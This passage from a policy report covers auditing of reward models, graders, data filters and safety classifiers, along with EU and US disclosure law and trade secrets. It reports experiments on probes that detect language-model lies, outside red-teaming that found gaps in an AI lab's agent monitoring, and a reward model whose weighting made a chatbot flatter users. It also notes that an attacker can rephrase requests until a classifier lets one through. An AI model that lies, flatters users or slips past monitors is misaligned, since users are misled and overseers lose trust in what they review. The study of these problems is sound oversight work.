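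Auditors at AAL-3 can examine the reward model itself, because everything the company does is in scope. Someone other than the company must pay them. They should detect most concealment and any large undisclosed training run, but a company could still deceive them by tampering with the monitoring equipment or colluding with others.

AAL-4 is meant to be reliable even if a company with ample resources tries hard to cheat. Several audit teams work independently, and they should detect even fairly small hidden training runs. They could still miss a method of evasion that nobody had thought of. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audits at this level might one day verify compliance with an AI agreement between the United States and China.

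Under the AAL scheme, AAL-1 is the recommended minimum for frontier AI, and AAL-2 is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Each higher level gives reviewers more of every kind of access, but a reviewer with one question about one system may not need a higher level. For example, an AAL-1 team could learn whether the reward model rewards flattery by querying it for an afternoon.

### What reviewers need for each kind of system

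For a reward model, the most useful access is the ability to submit any prompt and answer and see the score. With this, reviewers can run all the paired tests, and if they can also sample the chatbot's answers, they can run best-of-*n* tests. They can then identify a particular bias and measure its size, but they can't rule out others. They also can't tell why the model has the bias, so they can't predict whether the next version will share it.

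To find the cause of a problem in a reward model, auditors need the human choices it was trained on and the labelling instructions. With the model's weights, they can inspect its internal features and try out corrections. Training logs show which version scored the answers and how much its score counted relative to other signals. That balance seems to have been the problem with the GPT-4o update. Interviews can reveal doubts that nobody wrote down.

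Reviewers learn less from querying a data filter. They can submit known hazardous pages to measure the catch rate, or pages in different dialects to compare removal rates. But the company ran the filter on the training data months ago, perhaps with a different threshold. Reviewers therefore need the record of that run and random samples of the kept and removed pages. If the company has deleted the removed pages, nobody can measure what was lost without running the filter again on the original crawl. Access to weights matters only if the filter is a trained classifier, since a keyword filter has only a word list to inspect. To learn how the filter changed the chatbot, reviewers need the company to run an ablation.

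A safety classifier is the easiest of the three to test with queries, because it works on live messages. But an ordinary customer who gets a refusal can't tell whether it came from the classifier or the main model. Reviewers need to see the classifier's score or be able to turn the classifier off. They also need its training data, to check that their test messages aren't in it, and traffic logs, to check that the classifier covers every product. They should ask staff about exceptions, such as a large customer whose account skips the classifier.

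Documents alone are a poor substitute for any of this. Gomez and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, where auditors found that staff systematically failed to follow written procedures. They say that if a company withholds technical information, its auditors should offer only limited assurance and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions.

### How much access, data and computing power

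All tests that rely on queries assume that the answers come from the system the company actually uses. A dishonest company could send an auditor's queries to a better-behaved version. Goyal and colleagues included a related kind of cheating in their November 2026 experiments, which measured how much auditors gain from more access, queries and computing power.

Small neural networks, called *probes*, were trained to act as auditors. The probes differed in their access to the target model, the number of queries they received, and their number of parameters, and every combination was run 64 times. The lowest level of access was the model's final output. Higher levels added its raw score or word probabilities, and then its *hidden layers*, the intermediate calculations between input and output.

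The probes had three tasks: estimating the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, detecting when a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input, and detecting when a language model's reply was a lie. The score for the two detection tasks is the probability that a probe ranks a random dishonest response above a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

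| Task | Models audited | Effect of access | Effect of queries and computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | Cut the average error by 0.01 to 0.03 | More queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 for larger probes; a larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Detecting swapped responses | 1,500 small classifiers | Prediction alone gave 0.50; the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first 0.05 | Little gain beyond about 100 queries per model; larger probes rarely helped |
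| Detecting lies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | The hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13; each further layer added 0.01 or less | Going from 100 to 3,000 examples added 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them |

More queries can sometimes make up for less access to a model's hidden layers. In lie detection, a probe with 3,000 examples and no hidden layers scored 0.90, close to the 0.92 it scored with 100 examples and one hidden layer. With 3,000 examples and one hidden layer, it scored 0.98. But when the probe saw only the final prediction, no number of queries helped it detect swapped responses.

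Measuring a reward model's preference for long answers is much like estimating a fairness gap, because both are averages over outputs. If a reward model picks the longer answer about half the time, 100 test pairs give a standard error of 5 percentage points and 10,000 pairs give 0.5. Seeing the model's internals would add little. Confirming that the scores come from the reward model used in training is closer to the swapped-response task. If a company offers unlimited queries but no way to check which model is answering them, its auditors may precisely measure a model that was not the one used in training.

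The probes did much worse on new kinds of lies. With full access and the most data, their average score was 0.99 on the kind they were trained on and 0.67 on others, and more training examples often lowered the second score slightly. An auditor who builds a detector from known tricks should therefore not rely on it much to catch new ones.

The exact numbers warrant caution because each classifier had only five inputs and the researchers had labelled examples of cheating, which real auditors seldom have. The researchers also did not test the value of access to weights or training data, which separated success from failure in the auditing experiment by Marks and colleagues.

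### What companies have shown outsiders so far

Access has grown quickly in 2026. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR thanks Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier evaluations. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), its reviewers also considered what incentives the companies' training processes gave to AI agents. Considering those incentives is close to examining what a reward model or grader encourages, but it is not the same as testing one.

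In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators employee-like access (quoted in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). The pledge covers training pipelines as well as finished models, and Amodei cites the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks as a precedent. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), such evaluators can observe models during training and speak directly to employees. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

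Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive this access. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions but can require it to redact sensitive information.

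This power matters a good deal in practice. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and say that the redactions affected them. Readers know evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR about what it contains.

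Also in October, METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reported that outsiders with deep access had found gaps in what OpenAI's internal monitoring covered. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes wider coverage since then. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Both kinds of access would have helped in the Hugging Face case. With the training data, for example, investigators could have looked for a cause in a filter or a grader.

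### Too few reviewers, and who pays them

Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI at the end of 2025. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and the British government's institute had more than 100 technical staff. If five developers each had 40 systems in tier 1, and a full review of each system took two people three weeks, one round of reviews would take 1,200 person-weeks, or about 26 working years. Four rounds a year would require more than 100 full-time reviewers, a large share of the field.

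But outsiders don't need to do all of this. If the companies' own validators did the full reviews and outsiders repeated a tenth of them, about ten outsiders would be enough. Much of the work also requires more common skills. A software tester can feed empty files to a grader, and a statistician can compare a filter's removal rates. A lead auditor can hire them as subcontractors, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, and keep the scarce experts for the hardest questions. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, which should help, though training specialists takes time.

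An auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to go easy on the client, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result. Banks with something to gain from low risk estimates tended to produce them, and there is no obvious reason to expect auditors to behave differently. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better.

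Brundage and colleagues discuss paying auditors through insurers, a regulator-run fund or an industry levy, but find little evidence on which works best. In other fields, auditors often treat a client that provides 10% or 15% of their fees as a threat to their independence. AI auditors would find such a limit hard to meet because there are few frontier developers. It is easier to bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit and to publish the terms of each contract.

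Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic, even leaving fees aside. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has.

The point about authority is the strongest, since a bank supervisor's power comes from the law, while METR's access depends on Anthropic's permission. METR's work still has value. In three weeks, its employee found previously unknown weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring, and METR has told the public how much Anthropic redacted. But METR can't stop a launch, so someone else must have that power.

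### Weekly changes, and what software can check

A three-month audit of a system that changes every week will describe a version about twelve updates old. Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing each part of a system as often as its speed of change requires. Auditors would examine governance once or twice a year, review training runs and releases as they happen, and use software to monitor settings that can change at any time. They admit that nobody has agreed on how big a change should trigger a new review.

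Automatic checks can also save the audited teams work, because engineers no longer have to gather the same logs for every visit. Gomez and colleagues warn that the checking software needs auditing too, which could lead to an endless chain of checks. A practical way to avoid this is to plant a known fault each month, such as a reward model file with the wrong hash, and see whether the alarm goes off.

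Software can do only part of each check:

| Software can check | A person has to judge |
|---|---|
| Whether training loaded the approved reward model | Whether a new version is different enough to need a new review |
| How many stored pairs of answers the new version ranks differently | Whether those pairs still resemble what the chatbot writes |
| Whether a grader gives points for an empty file | Whether the marking guide rewards the right work |
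| What share of pages a filter removes, by topic and source | Whether the chatbot needs the missing pages |
| Whether every reply has a classifier record | What counts as harmful, and which attack to try next |
| Whether the owner closed a finding on time | Whether the repair worked, and whether to stop the launch |

People should make the final decision on any system in tier 1, though companies will be tempted to give the second column to a language model as well. This is because a reviewing model can share blind spots with the grader it reviews, even if they come from different companies. The model could still help by suggesting attacks or picking out odd pages for people to read.

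## What the law now asks AI developers to document

METR needs AI companies' permission to get access to them, but a regulator can demand documents without it. Auditors can also compare what a company wrote in these documents with what they find. The European Union has the most detailed rules, which cover some auxiliary systems by name and others only through general phrases about training.

### The European documentation form

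The EU's AI Act of 2024 has rules for *general-purpose AI models*, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Annex XI lists what the developer must document. This includes training methods and key design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them (artificialintelligenceact.eu), and what the model is designed to optimise for (Prighter, a compliance firm).

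Read strictly, those words cover the reward model. Reinforcement learning optimises for its score, so an exact answer would name it. But a developer could instead write "helpful and harmless answers", which describes what the company hopes the score measures, and few readers would object.

Developers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments published in July 2025. Under the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), a signatory must have documented at least the items in a standard form by the time it puts a model on the market. Six fields of the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* concern the training pipeline:

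| Field | Recommended length | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Main steps and methods of training, and what the model is designed to optimise for | 400 words | Regulators |
| How and why the developer made its key training choices | 200 words | Regulators |
| How the developer obtained and selected data, including labelling and the models used to generate synthetic data | 300 words | Regulators |
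| Data curation, such as filtering and cleaning | 300 words | Regulators and companies that build on the model |
| Methods for detecting unsuitable data sources, such as illegal content | 400 words | Regulators |
| Methods for dealing with biases in the training data | 200 words | Regulators |

These fields add up to 1,800 words, so a company with 200 auxiliary systems would have an average of nine words for each. Filters and synthetic-data generators clearly belong in these fields, but the form has no field for reward models, graders or the classifiers that screen a product in use. A developer must report the energy it used in training to two significant figures, if it can estimate it, but doesn't have to report how often its reward model agrees with people.

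The Commission's sample answer for the first field describes a model "post-trained on a dataset of human preferences for 10 epochs" (ten passes through the data). A reader could not tell from this whether the developer used a reward model, because some developers train directly on human preferences without one.

The regulators in the table are the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, and national authorities. They don't receive the form automatically. The AI Office has to request specific items, give its legal basis and purpose, and ask only for what is strictly necessary. National authorities get their items through the AI Office. All of them must keep the contents confidential under Article 78 of the Act. Companies that build on the model should get the items meant for them without asking, and can request more if they need it to understand the model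 or obey the law. The developer normally has 14 days to answer such a request. It must keep old versions of the form for ten years after the model goes on the market.

The public has no right to see the form, although the Code encourages developers to consider publishing parts of it. The Act separately requires developers to publish a summary of their training content.

### Why a reward model needs no form of its own

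The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) make it unlikely that the EU will treat each auxiliary system as a model that needs its own documentation. As a rough test, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Most reward models produce a number, so they fail the second condition even if they were built from a large language model.

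A model can also be out of scope because its purpose is narrow. One of the Commission's examples is a model that only transcribes speech, which falls outside the rules even though its training used ten times the threshold amount of compute. By the same reasoning, a safety classifier that only labels messages would also fall outside them.

A language-model judge is harder to classify because it can usually do many other things. But the Act's definition excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, and this exclusion probably covers a judge that the company built for itself and never released. If the judge is another developer's commercial model, that developer has to complete a form for it, but would have no reason to mention that the imagined company uses it to mark tests. Developers of free and open-source models generally don't have to complete the form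 unless the model is among the most advanced.

### A reward model on the form

The imagined company could describe version 4.2 of its reward model on the chatbot's form like this. The answers are invented, and each would arguably be acceptable.

| Field | The company's answer | What an auditor would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Training process | "After learning to predict text, the model was trained on human preferences to be helpful and safe." | Which version of the reward model scored the answers, how much its score counted against other signals, and whether anyone had validated it |
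| Reasons for key choices | "People compare answers more reliably than they write ideal ones." | Why the company chose this base model for the reward model, and which values it inherited |
| How data was obtained | "Contractors compared 600,000 pairs of answers under written instructions." | How often the contractors agreed, how often they preferred the longer answer, and how few spoke Hindi |
| Biases in training data | "We checked that the comparisons covered a wide range of topics." | Whether the reward model favours flattery or penalises honest doubt |
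| Models the chatbot was built from | "N/A" | That the reward model was built from another developer's open-weight model |
| Proof of authenticity | A hash of the chatbot's file | Whether training loaded the reward model that reviewers had approved |

The fifth answer is correct because that field covers only general-purpose models that the developer modified to make the chatbot. The company trained its chatbot from scratch, so it has nothing to list.

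The form would also have revealed little about the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI could have changed "human preferences" to "human preferences and user feedback" without disclosing how much weight it gave each. Based on OpenAI's explanation, that weighting seems to have been the problem.

A developer may write more than the form requires, and the inventory entry for the reward model would fill several of these gaps. The AI Office can also request additional information it needs, but its officials have to know enough to ask. This would be much easier if the form had one extra field listing every system whose score trained the model, with its version, base model and last validation date. For most companies this would be a short table, and similar graders could share a row.

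### Reports on the most advanced models

The Code's Safety and Security chapter has much stronger requirements, but the European Commission describes it as relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is among the most advanced if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

In the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chapter's first two examples of suitable safety measures are auxiliary systems: filters for training data, and monitors or filters for the model's inputs and outputs. Signatories must test how well their safety measures work, including against people who try to defeat them. They must also consider whether anyone has bypassed or switched off the measures, and whether the measures are likely to become less effective.

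This is close to what a bank would call validation. It would cover the imagined company's safety classifier and any filter that removes hazardous biology. It probably wouldn't cover the keyword filter that removes pages about breast cancer, because the company uses that filter to keep out obscene language, not to prevent a large-scale disaster.

The results go into a Model Report. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the company should send this report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, without being asked. The company may redact it only where national security law requires. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the full one.

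The report must describe every safety measure and its limitations. It only needs to give a high-level description of the training method and data, so any coverage of reward models and graders again depends on general wording.

The documentation rules cover the evaluation judge more closely. The company has to explain how it scored its evaluations and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An official could mark these samples and compare the results with the judge's marks. But if the judge is wrong 10% of the time, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that it marked all five samples correctly. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and with 50 the chance would fall to about 0.5%.

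The company must also describe how its model has been used to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. If it uses last year's chatbot to grade this year's, that use belongs in the report on last year's chatbot. An official who reads only the report on this year's chatbot could miss it.

Companies must keep the report current and send an update at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions. If the imagined company replaces its reward model every six weeks, it could use about four versions between regular updates. A deliberate change that seriously undermines the safety case requires an earlier update, before the changed model goes on the market. That rule works only if someone recognises how much a new reward model has changed the chatbot.

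After a serious incident, the company must analyse the root cause, including any failure of its safety measures. It must send a first report within two days for a major disruption to critical infrastructure and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident. The company might first document a faulty grader in this analysis, well after the grader had influenced the model's training.

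### Outside evaluators under the Code

The Code also makes outside evaluation the default for these models. A company can skip it if the new model is similar to or safer than one that has already passed, or if an early search finds no qualified evaluator. Evaluators should be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the company.

Under the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, evaluators get better access to a model than ordinary customers do. They may need its internal calculations, relevant training data, past test results, and a version with as few safeguards as possible. Most evaluations should appropriately be given at least 20 business days.

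However, the evaluators' task is to evaluate the main model. The chapter generally uses "model" to mean a general-purpose model with systemic risk, so the duty to provide access doesn't clearly extend to a reward model. An evaluator who suspects that the chatbot learned to flatter could measure the flattery, and could argue that the human preference data are "relevant training data". The company could more easily refuse a request to query the reward model itself.

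The Code lists internal audit among those who can assure the board that the company manages these risks properly. This gives internal auditors a reason to examine graders and filters, though the Code doesn't specifically mention auditing them.

### Documents for high-risk uses

The AI Act has separate rules for *high-risk* AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers. The company that provides the finished system must document it under Annex IV, which is more explicit than Annex XI about third-party components. In the European Commission's copy, this documentation covers the methods and steps of development, including any use of pre-trained systems or tools from third parties. According to the fuller extract from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the provider must explain how it used, integrated or modified these systems and tools, what its own system is designed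 to optimise for, and any trade-offs it made to meet the Act's requirements. Annex IV also covers labelling and data cleaning.

Suppose a small firm builds a hiring tool on the imagined company's chatbot. The firm has to write the Annex IV documents, but it didn't train the chatbot. Under the chatbot's form, the firm receives the section on data curation but not the sections on training and on biases in the data. If the reward model gives confident answers higher scores, the hiring tool might favour confident applicants, and the firm would have no document describing that risk.

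The firm can ask its suppliers for more, because the Act requires it to have a written agreement with suppliers of models, tools and components that covers the information and technical access it needs. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, made breaches of this duty punishable by a fine. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt unless the tool is a general-purpose model, so a free and open-source reward model could be exempt.

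Smaller companies will also get a simplified version of the Annex IV documents. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says this relief now covers firms with fewer than 750 employees and either annual turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million.

### Dates and powers after the 2026 amendment

The amendment delayed the rules for high-risk systems but made no change to Annex XI. The main dates are now these, including three for general-purpose models from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025):

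| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| December 2, 2026 | Bans on AI that produces sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| August 2, 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| December 2, 2027 | Rules for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring |
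| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems in products that already have EU safety rules |

The new rules generally do not apply to a high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date until its design changes significantly. Systems that public authorities use must comply by August 2, 2030, at the latest.

The December 2026 bans apply to systems made to produce such material, and to other systems that can foreseeably produce it and lack adequate safeguards. The European Union lists data cleaning and content classifiers among the possible safeguards. Whether a company may sell an image generator can therefore depend on how well its filters work. The law doesn't prescribe a specific form for proving that safeguards are adequate, but this would be hard to show without test records.

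The amendment also gave the AI Office stronger powers over products. The Office now supervises most AI systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, which would include the imagined chatbot. It can order the company to explain the system, provide access to it and preserve data and documents. It can inspect remotely or at business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. It can also appoint independent auditors to help.

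If a company obstructs an inspection, the AI Office can impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover. For a company with €10 billion in annual turnover, the maximum would be about €1.4 million a day.

An inspector with these powers could ask for the safety classifier's threshold history, since the classifier is part of the product. Access to the reward model is less certain because it remains in the training pipeline, but inspectors may examine any data or material relevant to their task. If the chatbot were breaking a rule because of its training with the reward model, it would be hard to deny that the reward model was relevant. If a company trains its models in California, inspectors would probably have to do most of this remotely, since they may enter only premises in the EU.

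The amended Act also lets developers use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to look for harmful bias in any AI model, if this is strictly necessary and they follow strict safeguards. A company could use this permission to check whether a filter or reward model treats ethnic groups differently, but this provision does not require it to.

### California and New York

American state laws focus on catastrophic risk and on what companies publish. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties. They must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and how they manage the risks from using their models internally. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and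 the role of any outside evaluators.

A safety classifier would probably appear in the framework as a way to reduce risk, and a monitor as part of managing internal use. The law does not require developers to describe reward models or graders. A large developer must explain how it uses outside evaluators, but it could comply by explaining that it rarely uses them. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company right at the law's revenue threshold.

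New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The law also creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. The department already supervises banks, so it should have staff who are familiar with model inventories.

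Neither law requires an outside audit. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required one every year, but the governor vetoed it.

Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether they cleaned or modified it and whether they used synthetic data. These disclosures can indicate whether a developer used filters or synthetic data generators, but the law does not require developers to report a filter's error rate. xAI, the developer of Grok, challenged the law in court.

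### Three federal proposals

Members of Congress had proposed three major bills on frontier AI by early December 2026, and none is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for certain harms their models cause to others. Most of its measures would start after 18 months.

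For auxiliary systems, evaluators inside the company could matter more than approval before release. An agency deciding whether to approve a finished chatbot may look only at the chatbot, while an evaluator working beside the engineers can ask them how a grader works on the day they change it. How much this helps would depend on the access the final law guarantees.

### Which systems the rules reach

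Here is how the main rules apply to each kind of auxiliary system. "Named" means the rule mentions the system or its function, even if a short description is enough to comply.

| System | Annex XI and the EU form | EU Safety and Security chapter | Annex IV (high-risk uses) | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filter | Named | Named | Named | Covered by general wording |
| Synthetic-data generator | Named | Covered by general wording | Covered by general wording | Not covered |
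| Reward model | Covered by general wording | Covered by general wording | Covered by general wording | Not covered |
| Grader | Covered by general wording | Covered by general wording | Covered by general wording | Not covered |
| Evaluation judge | Not covered | Covered by general wording | Covered by general wording | Covered by general wording |
| Safety classifier | Not covered | Named | Covered by general wording | Covered by general wording |
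| Monitor | Not covered | Named | Covered by general wording | Covered by general wording |

Some of these marks are judgement calls. The Safety and Security chapter and the state laws cover a data filter only if the company uses it to reduce a severe risk. A court could read "what the model is designed to optimise for" more strictly than most developers do, which would move reward models much closer to "named".

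The pattern probably reflects what worried lawmakers. They focused on training data because of copyright and illegal content, and on safeguards because of misuse. Neither set of concerns covers reward models and graders, although the imagined company ranked its reward model in the top tier.

### What developers publish by choice

Developers could fill these gaps without waiting for a law, but they have recently become less open. The 2025 *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scored companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because the researchers changed the questions and added companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

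Companies disclosed least about their training data, computing power, and how people used their models after release. Outsiders therefore learn little about filters and generators beyond what the law requires companies to publish. IBM's high score suggests that a company can disclose more and stay in business, though IBM competes less directly to build the most advanced models than some of the low scorers do.

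Some developers publish useful details about their graders. The Avalon-M1 team reported how many practice environments had leaked answers or scored work incorrectly, and how it repaired them. None of the American or European rules above would have required that much detail. Larger companies might prefer to keep such records private, partly because competitors could use them to build better graders.

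## Trade secrets and the cost of disclosure

Developers have two main reasons to keep the details of a reward model, marking guide or filter private. Rivals could copy them, and people who know exactly how a system scores or blocks text can learn to game it. These are good reasons not to publish everything, but much weaker reasons to withhold the details from an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement or a regulator with a legal duty to protect them.

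### What makes something a trade secret

*Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) defines information as a trade secret if it meets three conditions. People in the field must not generally know it or have ready access to it, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. US federal law has a similar test. Unlike a patent, a trade secret gives its owner no exclusive right, so a rival who discovers the same thing independently may use it.

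The hypothetical company's reward model probably qualifies as a trade secret, along with the 600,000 human choices behind it, because a rival would have to pay for equivalents. Maienza argues in *Trade secrets in the AI era* that an AI system's competitive edge often lies in how its developer trained it, so developers increasingly rely on trade secrets. The weights that combine several reward signals could qualify even if every signal is familiar, since the directive also covers the "precise configuration" of known components.

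Other facts about the same pipeline would not qualify as trade secrets. Competitors know that chatbot developers use reward models. A keyword list downloaded from a public website is not a secret either, although the company's additions to it might be.

The risk of gaming depends on the system. An attacker with a copy of the safety classifier could rewrite a dangerous request thousands of times on their own computer until one version passes, and the company's logs would show only the last attempt. Someone who knows the quality filter's rules could write advertising that gets into the training data. The risk is less direct for the reward model, because customers don't submit answers to it, but a published marking guide could end up in a later model's training data, and that model could learn what graders look for. Once the company has replaced a system, the case for keeping that system's thresholds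 and test questions secret is much weaker.

### What each audience may see

The public may learn a good deal without the company's help. Under the directive, anyone may study or test a publicly available product unless a valid legal duty, such as a contract, prevents it. A researcher can ask the chatbot a thousand questions and measure its tendency to give long answers, though the terms of service may forbid some kinds of testing. The directive also allows laws that, in the public interest, require companies to disclose trade secrets to the public or to authorities.

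Customers and hired auditors see what their contracts allow, and the company can sue them if they break a confidentiality agreement. The directive treats access during an audit required by law as lawful, but the auditors must still keep the secret. It also shields people who reveal wrongdoing in order to protect the public interest, so a confidentiality agreement should not stop an auditor from reporting, for example, that the company faked its safety tests.

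Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires regulators to protect trade secrets and source code, request only data that is strictly necessary for their task, store it securely, and delete it when they no longer need it. An inspector who takes a sample of the human choices in March might have to delete it before a similar fault appears in November, so it would be wise to keep detailed measurements in the inspection findings.

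Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 favours companies, because the Act leaves "strictly necessary" undefined and a company can often obstruct access just by claiming confidentiality. The first point is persuasive, since an official may not know which part of a pipeline caused a problem until they have looked at several. The second is weaker, because Article 78 gives companies no right to refuse a proper request. It limits what officials may request and how they must handle what they receive, but it also lists effective inspections and audits among the interests that confidentiality must protect. A company could still cause months of delay by disputing what is necessary.

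Article 74 of the Act gives source code extra protection. National authorities can see a high-risk system's code only if they need it to judge whether the system complies, and only after other tests and documents have proved insufficient. Leaving code until last suits most auxiliary systems anyway, because reviewers usually learn more from a reward model's scores than from the code that runs it.

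### When disclosure becomes a taking

The US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation. The main case applying this rule to trade secrets is the Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data that it submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency so it could sell pesticides. It objected when Congress let the agency publish much of this data and use it to assess competitors' products.

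The court agreed that trade secrets can be property. Whether disclosure would be a taking depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted the data:

| Date of submission | What the law then promised | Would disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | No explicit promise of secrecy | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | Secrecy for data that the company had marked as trade secrets, if the agency agreed | Yes, if the data were trade secrets and Monsanto received no adequate compensation |
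| After September 30, 1978 | Publication of most health and safety data | No |

Even for the middle period, Monsanto could claim compensation but could not stop the disclosure. The U.S. Supreme Court also observed that publication lets the public check the agency's decisions.

A future AI regulator should therefore announce what it will publish before it collects anything. It could also copy the pesticide law's distinction between test results and manufacturing processes. Under that law, the agency could generally release safety data but could reveal a process only if this was necessary to protect people or the environment from an unreasonable risk. For a reward model, the rate at which it prefers flattering answers is a test result, and the weights and human choices are part of the process.

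Advance warning is not always enough. A Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to give the state lists of their products' ingredients in order of amount, which the state could publish if doing so might reduce health risks. Tobacco Control Laws' *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly c/w United States Tobacco Co. v. Reilly* (2002) reports that a federal appeals court held that the law was an unconstitutional taking, because publication would expose the companies' trade secrets and probably cause them severe economic harm. A public list of reward signals and their weights would be rather like a list of ingredients, so a law requiring one would be easier to challenge than a law requiring test results.

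### xAI's case against California

California's AB 2013 is the first big test of these ideas for AI training. The law requires a public summary covering twelve topics, including where the data came from and how much there is. xAI sued on December 29, 2025, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets, forces it to speak and is too vague. It published a general summary the next day.

In March, a federal judge refused xAI's request to suspend California's AI training data law. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains that xAI had described what AI companies in general might want to hide, but had not alleged that its own datasets or cleaning methods were unusual. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's complaint about "generalizations and hypotheticals". The judge found xAI's free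 speech argument stronger and saw a distinct possibility that it would succeed, but that was not enough to block the law.

xAI appealed, and the appeals court heard arguments on November 18, 2026. According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), the court had not published a decision by November 28. The case in the lower court is on hold, and developers must still publish their summaries. xAI says that even a partial list of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replies that the company has not identified one specific secret that it would have to reveal.

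*xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have posted training data summaries without apparent difficulty, which weakens xAI's claim. The law also covers models released since January 2022, which may help xAI because it could not have known about the duty when it built the earlier ones. The paper also notes that California's SB 53 carries less legal risk because developers may redact trade secrets from what they publish.

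The free speech argument could matter more for reward models. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a ruling that would affect disclosure laws well beyond those covering training data. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises an opposing brief arguing that courts should review laws requiring accurate product information under a relaxed standard. Neither argument has much bearing on private audits, since a company that shows its reward model to an auditor in private is not speaking to the public.

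The judge's demand for specifics would be a good rule for audits too. If the company wants to withhold part of the reward model's record, it should name the item and explain how a rival or attacker could use it. If it just marks the whole file confidential, the auditor can't tell which parts are real secrets and which are only embarrassing.

### How bank examiners keep secrets

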